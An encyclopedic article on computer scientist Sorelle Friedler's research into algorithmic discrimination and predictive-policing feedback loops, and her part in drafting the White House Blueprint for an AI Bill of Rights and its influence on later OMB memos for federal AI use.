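# Sorelle Friedler and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

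## Friedler's career and research on unfair algorithms

Sorelle Friedler is a computer scientist at Haverford College in Pennsylvania who studies how algorithms discriminate and how outsiders can test them for discrimination. According to her CV (Friedler, 2025), she earned a doctorate at the University of Maryland in 2010 with a thesis on geometric algorithms for moving objects, spent two years as a software engineer at Google and began teaching at Haverford in 2012. Data & Society, a research institute where she has held fellowships, says in its profile *Sorelle Friedler* that she co-founded the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). FAccT belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. From July 2021 to December 2022 she worked at the White House, where she helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill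 of Rights, and she has since audited the content filters of AI systems. She joined the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, as a nonresident fellow in October 2024 and became chair of the ACM's US technology policy committee in August 2025.

Most of the algorithms she studies rely on machine learning. Such software derives its rules from past examples, such as records of which borrowers repaid their loans, instead of following rules written by a programmer. If the past decisions were biased, the derived rules can repeat the bias. US law covers part of this problem through the doctrine of disparate impact, which holds that a neutral-looking practice can discriminate through its unequal effects, whatever the intent. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) recounts that the company's high school diploma requirement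 had little to do with job performance and kept a disproportionate number of Black employees from promotion. Two White House offices later turned such ideas into policy: the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and published the Blueprint, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), whose memoranda bind federal agencies.

### Measuring disparate impact from data alone

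A company may refuse to disclose the algorithm it uses to hire people, and even a disclosed algorithm can be hard to explain in court. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, therefore looked for a test that needs only the data the algorithm works on. The paper appeared at a data mining conference in 2015, and its first author was a Haverford undergraduate.

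The paper starts from the 80% rule, a rule of thumb from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law against workplace discrimination. The rule divides the selection rate of the disadvantaged group by that of the advantaged group, and a result of 0.8 or less counts as a sign of disparate impact. If an employer selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.3 divided by 0.6, or 0.5, which falls below the threshold.

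The paper then considers how well someone who sees only the outcomes could guess each applicant's sex. The obvious strategy is to guess "man" for everyone the employer selected and "woman" for everyone else. That guess is wrong for 40% of the men and 30% of the women. The average of the two figures, 35%, is the balanced error rate, which gives both groups equal weight regardless of size. Guessing by coin toss would give a rate of 50%, so the outcomes provide a good deal of information about applicants' sex.

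Feldman and colleagues proved that the two views are equivalent. Some decision rule based on the data can fail the 80% test if and only if someone can predict group membership from the data with a balanced error of at most 1/2 − β/8, where β is the selection rate of the disadvantaged group. In the example, β is 0.3, so the bound is 0.4625, and the guesser's error of 0.35 is well below it.

In the proof, s is the selection rate for men. The guesser errs on a share β of the women and a share 1 − s of the men, so the balanced error is (1 + β − s)/2. Failing the 80% rule means that s is at least 1.25β, and substituting this into the formula gives the bound. Conversely, if someone can predict sex that well, "hiring" exactly the people they predict to be men produces a selection that fails the 80% rule.

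An auditor can apply this result by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other columns in the data. If even the best possible classifier's error stays above the bound, no algorithm that uses those columns can fail the 80% rule, and she can certify the data without seeing the company's software. The certificate depends on the quality of her classifier, though, since a stronger one might find a pattern that hers missed. The bound is also of little use when β is small. At a selection rate of 4% it is 0.495, almost the 0.5 error rate of random guessing. Feldman and colleagues pointed out that a firm could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group and hiring few of them.

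### Repairing the data, and what the repair costs

The paper also describes a way to repair data that fail the test. The method takes one numerical attribute at a time, such as a test score, and ranks people within their own group. It then gives everyone at the same rank the same new score, the median of the groups' original scores at that rank. In the paper's invented example, women average 550 on the SAT, the American college admissions test, with a standard deviation of 100, while men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. After the repair, both groups average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 and a woman with 750, each two standard deviations above their group's average, both receive 625. The ranking within each group stays the same, but the score no longer reveals a person's sex. The user can also move the scores only part of the way by choosing a setting between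 0 and 1.

The proof covers a single attribute. When there are several, the method repairs each one separately, so two repaired attributes could together still reveal a person's sex if they are correlated differently among men than among women.

The researchers tried the method on three datasets:

- 118 firefighters who took the promotion exam at issue in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court case of 2009, with race as the protected attribute
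- 1,000 German credit applicants, split into young and old at age 25
- 48,842 adults from US census data, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 and the protected attribute is sex

All three failed the 80% rule at first, and the repair brought all three above it. The loss of accuracy varied widely. Feldman and colleagues measured accuracy as one minus the balanced error in predicting the recorded outcome, so 50% again means guessing. A full repair lowered accuracy from about 74% to 72% on the census data, but from about 72% to 50% on the German credit data, which left the classifier useless. They suspected that the German data was the cause, because rival methods showed the same decline there. Some of the lost accuracy may also not be a flaw, because accuracy was measured against past outcomes, and where those outcomes were discriminatory, a fair classifier's predictions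 should differ from them.

The legal difficulty is harder to remove. Ranking a woman among women requires using her sex as an input. When decisions depend on a single score and a single cutoff, the repair amounts to setting a separate cutoff for each group. For example, a threshold of 625 on the repaired SAT scale is a threshold of 500 for men and 750 for women on the original one. US law forbids decisions that rest explicitly on a protected characteristic, which it calls disparate treatment. In *Ricci*, the employer set aside the results of a promotion exam because of their disparate impact, and the court found disparate treatment of the majority group. Feldman and colleagues acknowledged this "interesting circularity" in an appendix but did not resolve it.

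In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) criticised a related family of methods, which use group membership while training a model but hide it from the model afterwards. They argued that such a model still treats groups differently, through other attributes correlated with membership. They simulated a firm that had hired on work experience alone, in a population where men had more experience and women had longer hair. A method of this family nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with more than twelve years' experience because their hair was short, and favoured some long-haired men with less experience. Lipton and colleagues also proved that, for any required ratio of selection rates, the most accurate rule explicitly uses group membership to set a separate cutoff for each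 group.

They listed the 2015 repair as an alternative to the methods they criticized, and their results count against it less than the title suggests. The repair preserves the order of people within each group on every attribute, which the hair-length model did not. But it still treats groups differently, which they thought unavoidable and whose legal status they described as debated. Anyone who uses the repair has to defend it as a policy, because the mathematics does not remove the question of whether such treatment is acceptable.

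Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, built a common benchmark to compare the 2015 repair with competing methods, and presented the results at FAccT in 2019. They ran the methods on five datasets, splitting each at random ten times into two thirds for training and one third for testing. No method was consistently best on accuracy or fairness. More troubling, the same method's fairness scores changed from split to split, so a vendor could pass or fail a fairness test depending on how the data happened to be split.

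Later work has confirmed the problem and partly explained it. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) compared models on a bank's marketing data, cleaned in different but defensible ways. The ranking of models by predictive performance held fairly steady, with an average correlation of 0.75 between cleaning methods. For the ranking by fairness, the correlation was 0.04, so the fairest model under one method could be among the least fair under another. A rerun with the algorithms from Friedler's comparison showed the same instability. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) traced much of this instability to the habit of judging a few individual models. Averaging many models trained on data from COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, reduced the gap between groups in false positive rates to between 1.8% and 3%, far less than the literature often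 reports. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) tests whether common practices, such as dropping the sensitive attribute, hold up when the data shift, partly using the same census data as the 2015 paper.

### Feedback loops in predictive policing

The 2015 method takes a dataset as given. In policing, the data depend on earlier decisions, because officers record crime where their software has sent them. Kristian Lum and William Isaac had shown in a 2016 simulation of Oakland, California, that PredPol, a widely used program for allocating patrols, would keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues set out to prove why this happens.

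They modelled a police department as an urn with red and black balls, one colour for each of two districts. Each day the department draws a ball, sends its only officer to the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour, which makes a return visit more likely. When both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run share of red balls is random, and its distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start, so the department never learns that the districts are alike. The outcome is worse when the rates differ even slightly. With rates of 10% and 11%, the share of patrols going to the second district tends to 100%.

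Calls from residents reduce the effect but do not remove it, since people report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues proposed discarding some of the incidents that officers discover, based on how often they visit each district. If police visit one district 90% of the time and another 10%, the department would discard 90% of the incidents officers discover in the first and 10% of those in the second, so that frequent visits no longer inflate the count. This only requires filtering the data that go into the vendor's software, not access to the software itself.

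They tested the filter on the Oakland data, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. Of two districts with many recorded incidents, the busier one should have received 56.7% of the patrols. The uncorrected urn model sent all of them there, while the corrected one settled near the right share. In 300 simulated years of PredPol itself, the uncorrected forecasts varied widely, while the corrected ones fluctuated around the right ratio, still with a lot of noise. These results assume that officers and residents record crime in proportion to how much occurs. Ensign and colleagues cited considerable evidence that reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, and conceded that their correction might fail without this assumption, so the problem they identified is better established than their solution.

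### Two assumptions that no dataset can settle

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian also examined whether recorded data match reality. They distinguished three "spaces" in any decision. The construct space holds the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as an applicant's perseverance. The observed space holds what the decision-maker can measure, such as answers to a questionnaire. The decision space holds the outcomes. They defined a procedure as fair if people who are close together in the construct space receive similar decisions. Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so any claim that a procedure is fair relies on assumptions about it.

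One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements reflect the true differences between people with little distortion. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the qualities that matter, so any large gap in the measurements comes from how they were made. The second can also express a policy. For example, a college may accept that applicants from poor schools are less well prepared and still refuse to hold it against them.

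No mechanism is right under both assumptions. If the measurements are sound, treating people with similar records similarly is fair, and equalising the groups is unfair to whichever group is actually better qualified. If the measurements are skewed against a group, treating similar records similarly carries the skew into the decisions, and only a mechanism that equalises the groups avoids discrimination. Yes-or-no decisions also give opposite answers to two nearly identical applicants on either side of the cutoff, even if the measurements are perfect.

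The 2015 repair assumes the "we're all equal" view. It corrects the gap in the SAT example if a flawed test caused it but introduces an error if the gap was real, and the data look the same in both cases.

Friedler's impossibility result is easy to confuse with a better-known theorem about error rates. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) restates that theorem as an equation relating a tool's false positives and misses to how often its flags are correct and how common the predicted event is. Suppose half of one group reoffends and a fifth of another. A tool flags 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of its flags are correct in each. It must then wrongly flag 20% of the harmless people in the first group and 5% in the second. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) showed that this conflict eases considerably once people accept small gaps between groups, and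 *Embracing Contradiction* adopts that view. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) derives new impossibility results for fairness measured as a ratio between groups, as in the 80% rule. Friedler's result has not softened in the same way, because tolerating small gaps does not help a college find out whether its test scores are skewed.

### Five traps

In 2019 Friedler and her coauthors, including a legal scholar and two social scientists, critiqued her own field in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019). They argued that fairness is a property of a whole institution, such as a court or an employer, and that researchers make a category error when they treat it as a property of the software it uses. They named five traps that follow from this error.

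The framing trap is to model too little of the system. A risk score may come with a guarantee that racial disparities stay below some limit, but the guarantee depends on judges following the score. Judges sometimes override it, and if they do so more readily for some defendants than for others, the guarantee may be meaningless. The portability trap is to carry a tool from one setting to another. Programmers learn to write code that can be reused this way, but even two court districts can differ in what fairness requires.

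Selbst and colleagues cite the 2015 paper in their discussion of the formalism trap, which is mistaking a formula for the concept it represents. In law, the 80% rule is only the first step. The employer may respond that its test is job-related and a business necessity, and the plaintiff may then show that a less discriminatory alternative would work as well. "Thinking about disparate impact as the 80% threshold alone is incorrect," Selbst and colleagues wrote. Feldman, Friedler and their co-authors had noted the business necessity defence in 2015, but their theorem does not account for it.

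The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) gives the examples of people who game the system and dominant groups who use technology to stay in power. The solutionism trap is assuming that the best answer involves technology.

Researchers have largely accepted the critique but found it hard to act on. De Troya et al. (2025), at FAccT, draw on it to explain what gets lost when different disciplines describe the same harmful system. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, assume that unfairness arises from interactions among people, software and AI. They offer a procedure for finding such hazards while a system is still being designed, and report that systematic methods for doing so remain limited.

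## Writing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights at the White House

In July 2021 Friedler took leave from teaching to become OSTP's Assistant Director for Data and Democracy. She was the first person to hold that title, according to Haverford College's *Sorelle Friedler Joins White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*. She joined a new science and society team under Alondra Nelson, a sociologist whose post was the first created to bring social science into federal science policy. Ami Fields-Meyer was the team's chief of staff. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had written the 2015 disparate impact paper and much else with Friedler, worked with her as Assistant Director for Science and Justice until August 2022. Friedler's appointment ended in December 2022, according to her CV, and one of the grants that supported it ended the same month, though some accounts have her staying into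 2023.

### Who paid for the post

Friedler worked for the government on loan from her college. The MacArthur Foundation's *The Corporation of Haverford College* describes this as a faculty assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal offices recruit specialists from universities and think tanks for hard-to-fill posts. The home institution typically keeps paying the person's salary and benefits, as the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* explains.

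Friedler's CV lists two grants for "OSTP Data and Democracy Support", about $185,000 from the Ford Foundation and $189,000 from the MacArthur Foundation. The Ford Foundation's *The Corporation of Haverford College*, however, records $209,500, of which Ford approved $125,500 in July 2021 and the rest in August 2022. The MacArthur Foundation records $134,885 over 18 months. The foundations' figures total $344,385, about $30,000 less than the CV's. The published figures do not show why the totals differ or how much of the money went to her salary.

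The Washington Examiner criticised outside influence on Biden's AI policy in the case of another official, Ben Buchanan. Georgetown University paid his salary and was reimbursed by the government each month, while a single charity, Open Philanthropy, supplied nearly all the funding of the research centre he came from. A critic could raise a similar worry about Friedler's post, since foundations with an interest in a policy helped pay for one of the people who wrote it. Her link to the donors was in one respect closer than Buchanan's, because the grants were for the White House assignment itself. Both foundations published the grants and named OSTP as the destination, so the link was easy to see.

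### From an opinion article to a white paper

The Blueprint began with an article in *Wired* in October 2021, in which OSTP's director and Nelson called for a "bill of rights" for an age of AI. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, summarised their proposal in *Support the OSTP AI Bill of Rights* (2022). People would have a right to know when AI influences a decision about their civil rights, freedom from AI that nobody has carefully audited, freedom from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance, and a right to recourse when an algorithm harms them. The article suggested that the government could enforce these rights by refusing to buy products that violated them, requiring its contractors to respect them, or adopting new laws.

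OSTP spent the following year consulting, according to an appendix to its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). It held six public panels. Friedler opened the fourth, on AI and democratic values, which dealt with how to design non-discriminatory and explainable systems. Kristian Lum, whose simulation of policing in Oakland had preceded Friedler's work on feedback loops, spoke at the panel on criminal justice. A request for information on biometric technologies, such as facial recognition, drew 130 responses, and about 300 people attended two listening sessions. OSTP also met with Google, Meta, Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce and civil liberties groups.

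Much of the delay came from inside the government. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix (2022), in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that OSTP needed every agency to be comfortable with the text and tested draft ideas on problems the agencies were working on. In April 2022 Nelson promised publication in May. By the autumn nothing had appeared, and CAIDP was collecting signatures for a letter of complaint. OSTP released the Blueprint on October 4, before the letter was finished. The final text kept the four rights, some in broader form, but dropped most of the means of enforcing them. For example, the threat to refuse to buy offending products was reduced to a promise of new "policies and guidance" on federal purchases, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022).

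The Blueprint names no individual authors, and Venkatasubramanian spoke to Hendrix of "a whole team of us", so Friedler's share is hard to isolate. Her CV lists the Blueprint under OSTP's name. She, Nelson and Fields-Meyer signed the post that announced it, and suggested there that project managers developing AI products use it as a checklist and parents as a set of questions for schools. Two months later, the moderator of a debate introduced her as the official who led OSTP's policy on AI and automated systems, including the Blueprint.

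Some passages in the Blueprint resemble her research. OSTP told developers to test for correlations between demographic information and the other attributes in their data, much as the 2015 paper tried to predict a person's sex from the remaining columns. It also warned that a tool validated in one place may not work in another, a problem the 2019 paper called the portability trap. But Venkatasubramanian co-wrote both papers, so the resemblance does not show which of them, if either, drafted those passages.

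### Five principles and a test of impact

OSTP addressed the five principles directly to members of the public:

- **Safe and effective systems.** Developers should consult the people affected, test a system before use and monitor it afterwards, and be prepared not to deploy it at all.
- **Algorithmic discrimination protections.** Systems should not contribute to unjustified different treatment or impacts based on race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic.
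- **Data privacy.** Companies should collect only the data they need for the specific context and should seek consent where people can meaningfully give it.
- **Notice and explanation.** People should know when an automated system is in use and how it contributed to a decision about them.
- **Human alternatives, consideration and fallback.** People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can fix problems.

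Under a two-part test, the principles cover systems that are automated and could "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. OSTP defined an automated system as almost any use of computation to make or aid decisions, inform policy or collect data. The definition excludes only passive infrastructure, such as web hosting.

The test omits a definition of AI by design. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that logistic regression, a simple and long-established statistical method, "could be AI" to someone selling a product but not to someone who would rather not discuss it. Alex Engler, a Brookings fellow who studied AI policy, added in the same interview that many of the models behind mortgage approvals and property appraisals are simple. A law aimed at advanced technology could miss them.

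The drawback of this approach is its breadth. OSTP's examples include smart home systems, plagiarism detectors and controls for the electrical grid, although it added that safeguards should be proportionate to the harm at stake. Venkatasubramanian recalled that during the consultation on biometrics, people objected strongly that OSTP had looked at the technology too broadly and ignored their definition of it. He answered that everyone with a stake in such a definition pushes for the one that suits them, while the government should be concerned with who gets hurt. That is a good reason to distrust the industry's definitions, but it does little to help a company with a borderline product decide whether the principles apply.

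The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, was also writing a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, as Congress had ordered, and expected to release it that winter. OSTP presented NIST's work as one way to put the principles into practice, but did not explain how companies should combine the two documents.

The test counts harm to communities as well as to individuals. Friedler explained why at the December 5, 2022 debate transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). A social network can collect information about someone who never joined it from what her friends share, and a system can infer things about a person from where she lives. Neither may know that a system has evaluated her, so an investigator may find the harm only by looking at the whole community.

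The technical companion takes up most of the Blueprint's 73 pages. For each principle it gives examples of past harm, a list of what people should expect of automated systems, and cases where a law, agency or company already does something similar. Friedler told the Brookings audience that the expectations were the most useful part, "a sort of checklist for action".

### How the Blueprint applies to a hiring tool

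The Blueprint covers software that ranks job applications and passes the best ones to a recruiter. The software counts as an automated system because it uses computation to aid a decision, even though a person makes the final choice. A spreadsheet formula that did the same would count too. The software also affects access to employment, which OSTP lists among the opportunities it wants to protect.

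Before buying, the company should consult the people the tool will affect and examine the data behind it. It should not use an attribute just because that attribute is linked to past hiring. The companion gives the example of an Amazon tool that learned from a mostly male workforce and marked down applications containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The company should look for and remove such proxies, which are attributes that stand in for a protected characteristic. If it keeps one, it should at least limit that proxy's weight in the tool and monitor the results.

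The next step is disparity testing. If the tool forwards 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio of 0.9 passes the 80% rule, but OSTP set no such threshold. If such a gap appears while the tool is in use, the company should document it and justify continuing to use the tool.

The testing should also cover subgroups, because gaps between them can occur even when overall rates are equal. Suppose the tool forwards 30 of 40 white women, 10 of 40 Black women, 10 of 40 white men and 30 of 40 Black men. It then forwards half of the women, half of the men, half of the Black applicants and half of the white applicants, but it forwards Black women and white men at a third of the rate of white women and Black men.

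Another check is calibration, which means that a given score predicts equally good performance in every group. The theorem on error rates in Friedler's field implies that a tool often cannot satisfy all such measures at once. OSTP asked for "a broad set" of measures without ranking them, so the company has to decide which matters most.

If the tests reveal a disparity, the company should compare several models and choose the one with the least adverse impact, or change the input data. If neither works well enough, it should reconsider using the tool. OSTP advised against feeding demographic information into the system itself but made an exception for using a system "to counter discrimination". The exception could cover methods like the 2015 repair, which ranks women among women and men among men, but it does not make them lawful because a white paper cannot change the rules on disparate treatment.

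Applicants should learn in advance that the company uses the tool, who built it, and how to ask for a human review where appropriate. Rejected applicants should get an explanation with the decision or soon afterwards. The recruiter needs training against automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. After launch, the company should keep monitoring the results, let independent evaluators examine the tool, and publish an impact assessment whenever possible.

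### No legal force

Employers did not have to follow the Blueprint. OSTP stated on the second page that it "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy" and creates no right anyone could enforce against the government in court. A rejected applicant would still have to rely on existing discrimination law. The HR Policy Association's *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), written for employers, described it as a step back from the original call. The Computing Research Association's *White House Announces New Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* noted that OSTP had not recommended any legislation either. Engler, who otherwise defended the Blueprint, told Hendrix that it was probably a mistake to call a long advisory document a bill of rights.

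Venkatasubramanian replied in the same interview that OSTP has no power to make laws or regulations, and that waiting for Congress might have produced nothing. His hope that laws would follow has a precedent. A member of the Brookings Institution audience pointed out that a 1973 federal advisory report on computers and citizens' rights led to the Privacy Act of 1974 within a year or so.

Friedler gave a different answer at the debate, arguing from product safety that it is better to prevent harm than to wait until "you are litigating this in court". As a former software engineer, she pointed out that testing before release and monitoring afterwards were already standard in the industry. She wanted companies to add disparity testing and to think more carefully about the role of people, including how someone gets help when the system is wrong. She admitted that some of these practices are "tricky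 to do well", and suggested that trustworthy AI could become a competitive advantage.

This shows that the expectations are realistic, since companies already do much of the work, but it is a less convincing answer to the lack of enforcement. A vendor whose customers never ask about disparities has little commercial reason to look for them, and Friedler did not explain what would make such a vendor change.

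### Police and national security

OSTP's disclaimer also states that the principles do not limit any lawful activity of law enforcement or intelligence agencies. It cites reasons such as the need to protect sources and methods, which could make it unwise to notify a suspect. The Blueprint still lists predictive policing and facial recognition among the systems it is meant to cover, so the exemption is not complete. But the disclaimer lets the agencies themselves argue that a principle does not suit their work.

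Harlan Yu, who heads Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, told the Brookings Institution audience that he was "extremely troubled" by the disclaimer because people need protection most in these areas. He accepted that the White House may have been unable to publish the document without it. Jerome Greco, a supervising attorney at the Legal Aid Society in New York, was harsher, arguing that an explicit exemption emboldens agencies already used to escaping scrutiny. He noted that several amendments in the original Bill of Rights were written to restrain the same powers.

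Greco gives the example of police who run a photograph through facial recognition software, then ask a witness to choose from a set of photographs that includes the match. The prosecution relies on the witness and never presents the software's result as evidence, so the defence has no hearing at which to challenge it. If notice were required, the defendant would at least know that the software had been involved.

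Friedler did not respond to this objection when Yu raised it or when Greco returned to it. The moderator moved on to data privacy without pressing her. Venkatasubramanian had gone a little further in October, when he told Hendrix that the concerns about police technology were well known, that there was "very little governance", and that the subject was still "work in progress".

### Reviewers who dare not overrule the machine

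Greco also doubted that human review works. A judge who overrides a risk score takes the blame if the case ends badly, whereas a judge who followed the score can point to its advice. Elected judges and employees hoping for promotion understand this, so a right to human review may not help people much unless the reviewer can disagree without suffering for it.

OSTP knew of the problem. In one of its examples, a hospital refused a patient pain medication because its software had confused her records with her dog's. She found the error, but her doctors were afraid to override the system. The companion asks organisations to train reviewers, to check whether human involvement improves the results, and to make sure that reviewers' decisions take effect in the software. These steps help reviewers who are willing to disagree with the system but do little about their fear of the consequences, which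 is Greco's point. He conceded that he had no full solution, and Friedler, who had earlier called for careful thought about people's role in such systems, did not take up the objection.

### Uneven action by federal agencies

The White House announced a list of agency actions with the Blueprint, and the Blueprint's defenders often cited the list as proof that the principles would have practical effect. The status of these actions varied widely, as the examples below from the White House fact sheet show.

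| Agency | Action | Status on October 4, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and Department of Justice | Guidance on hiring algorithms and disability | Available since May 2022 |
| Department of Labor | Guide to what the Blueprint means for workers | Available |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Confirmation that lenders must explain credit denials even if they use complex algorithms | In effect under existing law |
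| Department of Health and Human Services | Ban on discrimination by algorithms in clinical decisions | Proposed rule |
| Federal Trade Commission | Rules on commercial surveillance and algorithmic discrimination | Under consideration |
| Department of Housing and Urban Development | Guidance on tenant screening | Promised |
| Department of Education | Recommendations on AI in teaching | Promised for early 2023 |

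Engler thought it right to leave the details to agencies that know their sectors. At the Brookings Institution, he said that an agency that wants to act will probably produce better policy than a general AI law would, but "if the agency doesn't want to do it, you get nothing". He found very little on insurance or access to education, and almost nothing on law enforcement. Agencies' recent record was also a warning, since only the health department had answered properly when the Trump administration ordered agencies to report on their authority to regulate AI.

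Even a willing agency may lack the power to act. Engler told Hendrix that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can enforce discrimination law against an employer that uses a hiring tool, but not against the vendor that built it. In the hiring example, the company would have to answer for software that only the vendor fully understands. Venkatasubramanian pointed to a partial remedy, a separate office in the Department of Labor that can set hiring rules for any company with a federal contract.

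Yu saw the unevenness as a reason for the White House to get involved. On his first day in office, Biden had told agencies to plan how they would address racial discrimination, but by Yu's count only a handful of the plans dealt with technology at all. When the moderator of the Brookings Institution debate asked Friedler whether change had to start with federal agencies, she replied that they were already acting and that the audience should also keep industry in mind. She did not say how the White House would get inactive agencies to act.

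## How the Blueprint entered binding rules for federal agencies

When the White House published the Blueprint, agencies could choose whether to follow it. A year later, in October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. One provision required OMB to set mandatory minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. The practices were to draw on the Blueprint and NIST's risk framework and cover public consultation, data quality, disparate impact, notice and human review of adverse decisions.

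Friedler had left the White House by then. In *How the AI Executive Order and OMB memo introduce accountability* (2023), Friedler, Haven and Chen welcomed the move from voluntary commitments to "hard accountability". They also warned that an executive order cannot give agencies new powers over private companies, and that the next president can undo it.

OMB published a draft memo two days after the order, so its staff must already have been working on it. In *Response to OMB's Artificial Intelligence Draft Memorandum*, Friedler and Chen (2023) urged OMB to keep the minimum practices and the ban on systems that lack them. OMB kept both in the Biden AI memo of March 28, 2024, but they were already in the draft, so this does not show that the comment had any influence.

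Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 when he returned to office in January 2025 and told OMB to revise the memo within 60 days. OMB issued the Trump administration's AI memo on April 3.

### How the memos work

Both memos cover AI that agencies build or buy. OMB tells agencies that no system is too simple to count as AI, so the memos cover logistic regression, but they exclude software that only follows rules written by people. They therefore exclude the spreadsheet formula that the Blueprint would cover.

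Most of the duties apply only to riskier systems, which the Biden AI memo called "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" and the Trump AI memo calls "high-impact". Both memos require the system's output to serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects, for example on civil rights, health or access to public services. OMB also lists purposes that it presumes to qualify, which in the Trump AI memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), include diagnosing patients, hiring federal staff, forecasting crime and identifying suspects. Federal police therefore have to follow the rules, but intelligence agencies do not have to apply the minimum practices, and neither memo covers national security systems.

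Suppose an agency wants software that flags benefit claims as possibly fraudulent, one of the listed purposes. Under the Trump AI memo, it must first test the software and write an impact assessment covering the expected benefit, data quality, costs and possible effects on civil rights. A colleague who did not work on the software reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. Once the software is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who use it and provide human oversight. Claimants must have access to a timely human review and an appeal "when appropriate", and the agency should collect feedback from users and the public. If the agency does not meet these requirements, it must "safely discontinue use" of the software.

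Each agency's Chief AI Officer may waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate that decision, must recertify each waiver every year and must normally publish a summary of it. The Trump AI memo also exempts small, temporary pilots that the officer has certified.

The Chief AI Officer also maintains the agency's inventory of AI use cases, which is the main way outsiders can see how the agency applies the rules. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list their individual uses.

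### What OMB took from the Blueprint

In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) trace the path from the Blueprint to the two memos. An appendix compares the testing requirements in the Blueprint and the Biden AI memo. Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, was also lead author on the 2019 paper about the five traps.

| Subject | Blueprint (2022) | Biden AI memo (2024) |
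|---|---|---|
| Aim | "will work in its real-world context" | "will work in its intended real-world context" |
| Standard | "should follow domain-specific best practices, when available" | "should follow domain-specific best practices, when available" |
| Conditions | "should mirror as closely as possible the conditions" of use | "should mirror as closely as possible the conditions" of use |
| People | "the roles of any human operators or reviewers" | "feedback from human operators, reviewers, employees, and customers" |
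| Poor results | "the possibility of not deploying the system" | "or else the agency should not use the AI" |

The overlap between OMB's rules and the Blueprint is too close to be a coincidence. Friedler and Selbst also point to who decides which harms matter. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, while OMB, like OSTP, named the effects that call for protection.

Other parts of the Blueprint did not make it into the memo, which gave little attention to data privacy, one of the five principles. Friedler and Selbst report anecdotally that some officials think the Privacy Act of 1974 already does everything necessary. OMB also set a higher threshold for coverage than OSTP. OSTP had covered any system that could "meaningfully impact" people, whereas OMB required the output to be a principal basis for a decision.

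One passage in OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Biden AI memo, asked agencies to check whether a model could use other attributes as proxies for a protected characteristic. Friedler's 2015 test for disparate impact addressed the same problem.

### What the Trump administration kept and cut

The Trump AI memo has about 9,700 words, compared with 14,700 in its predecessor. OMB kept the definition of AI, the Chief AI Officers, the inventories, most of the minimum practices and the requirement to stop using systems that lack them. It dropped the requirement to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision, and the option to refuse such a decision in favour of a human one. It also removed the words "equity" and "bias", the check for proxies, and the presumption that election systems and many uses in education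 are risky.

The new testing passage also contains none of the shared phrases in the table above. It keeps, almost word for word, an instruction that OMB itself had added in 2024 on how to test a product whose code the agency cannot see. Agencies must still test, but the rules no longer include the Blueprint's account of how to do it well.

Some cuts may be simple editing, since merging the two risk categories made parts of the old text redundant. Friedler and Selbst accept this but think the cuts on discrimination were deliberate. The Biden AI memo directed agencies to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias", or that decreased equity. Under the new memo, they are to look for effects that may break existing law and adopt "appropriate mitigations", which gives a reluctant official wide discretion.

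Friedler and Selbst also conclude that the set of covered systems stayed largely the same. That is formally correct, but OMB made it easier to take a system out of that set. Under the Biden AI memo, only the Chief AI Officer could decide, after a documented risk assessment, that a use on the presumed list did not qualify. Now another official can make that decision and notify the officer in writing.

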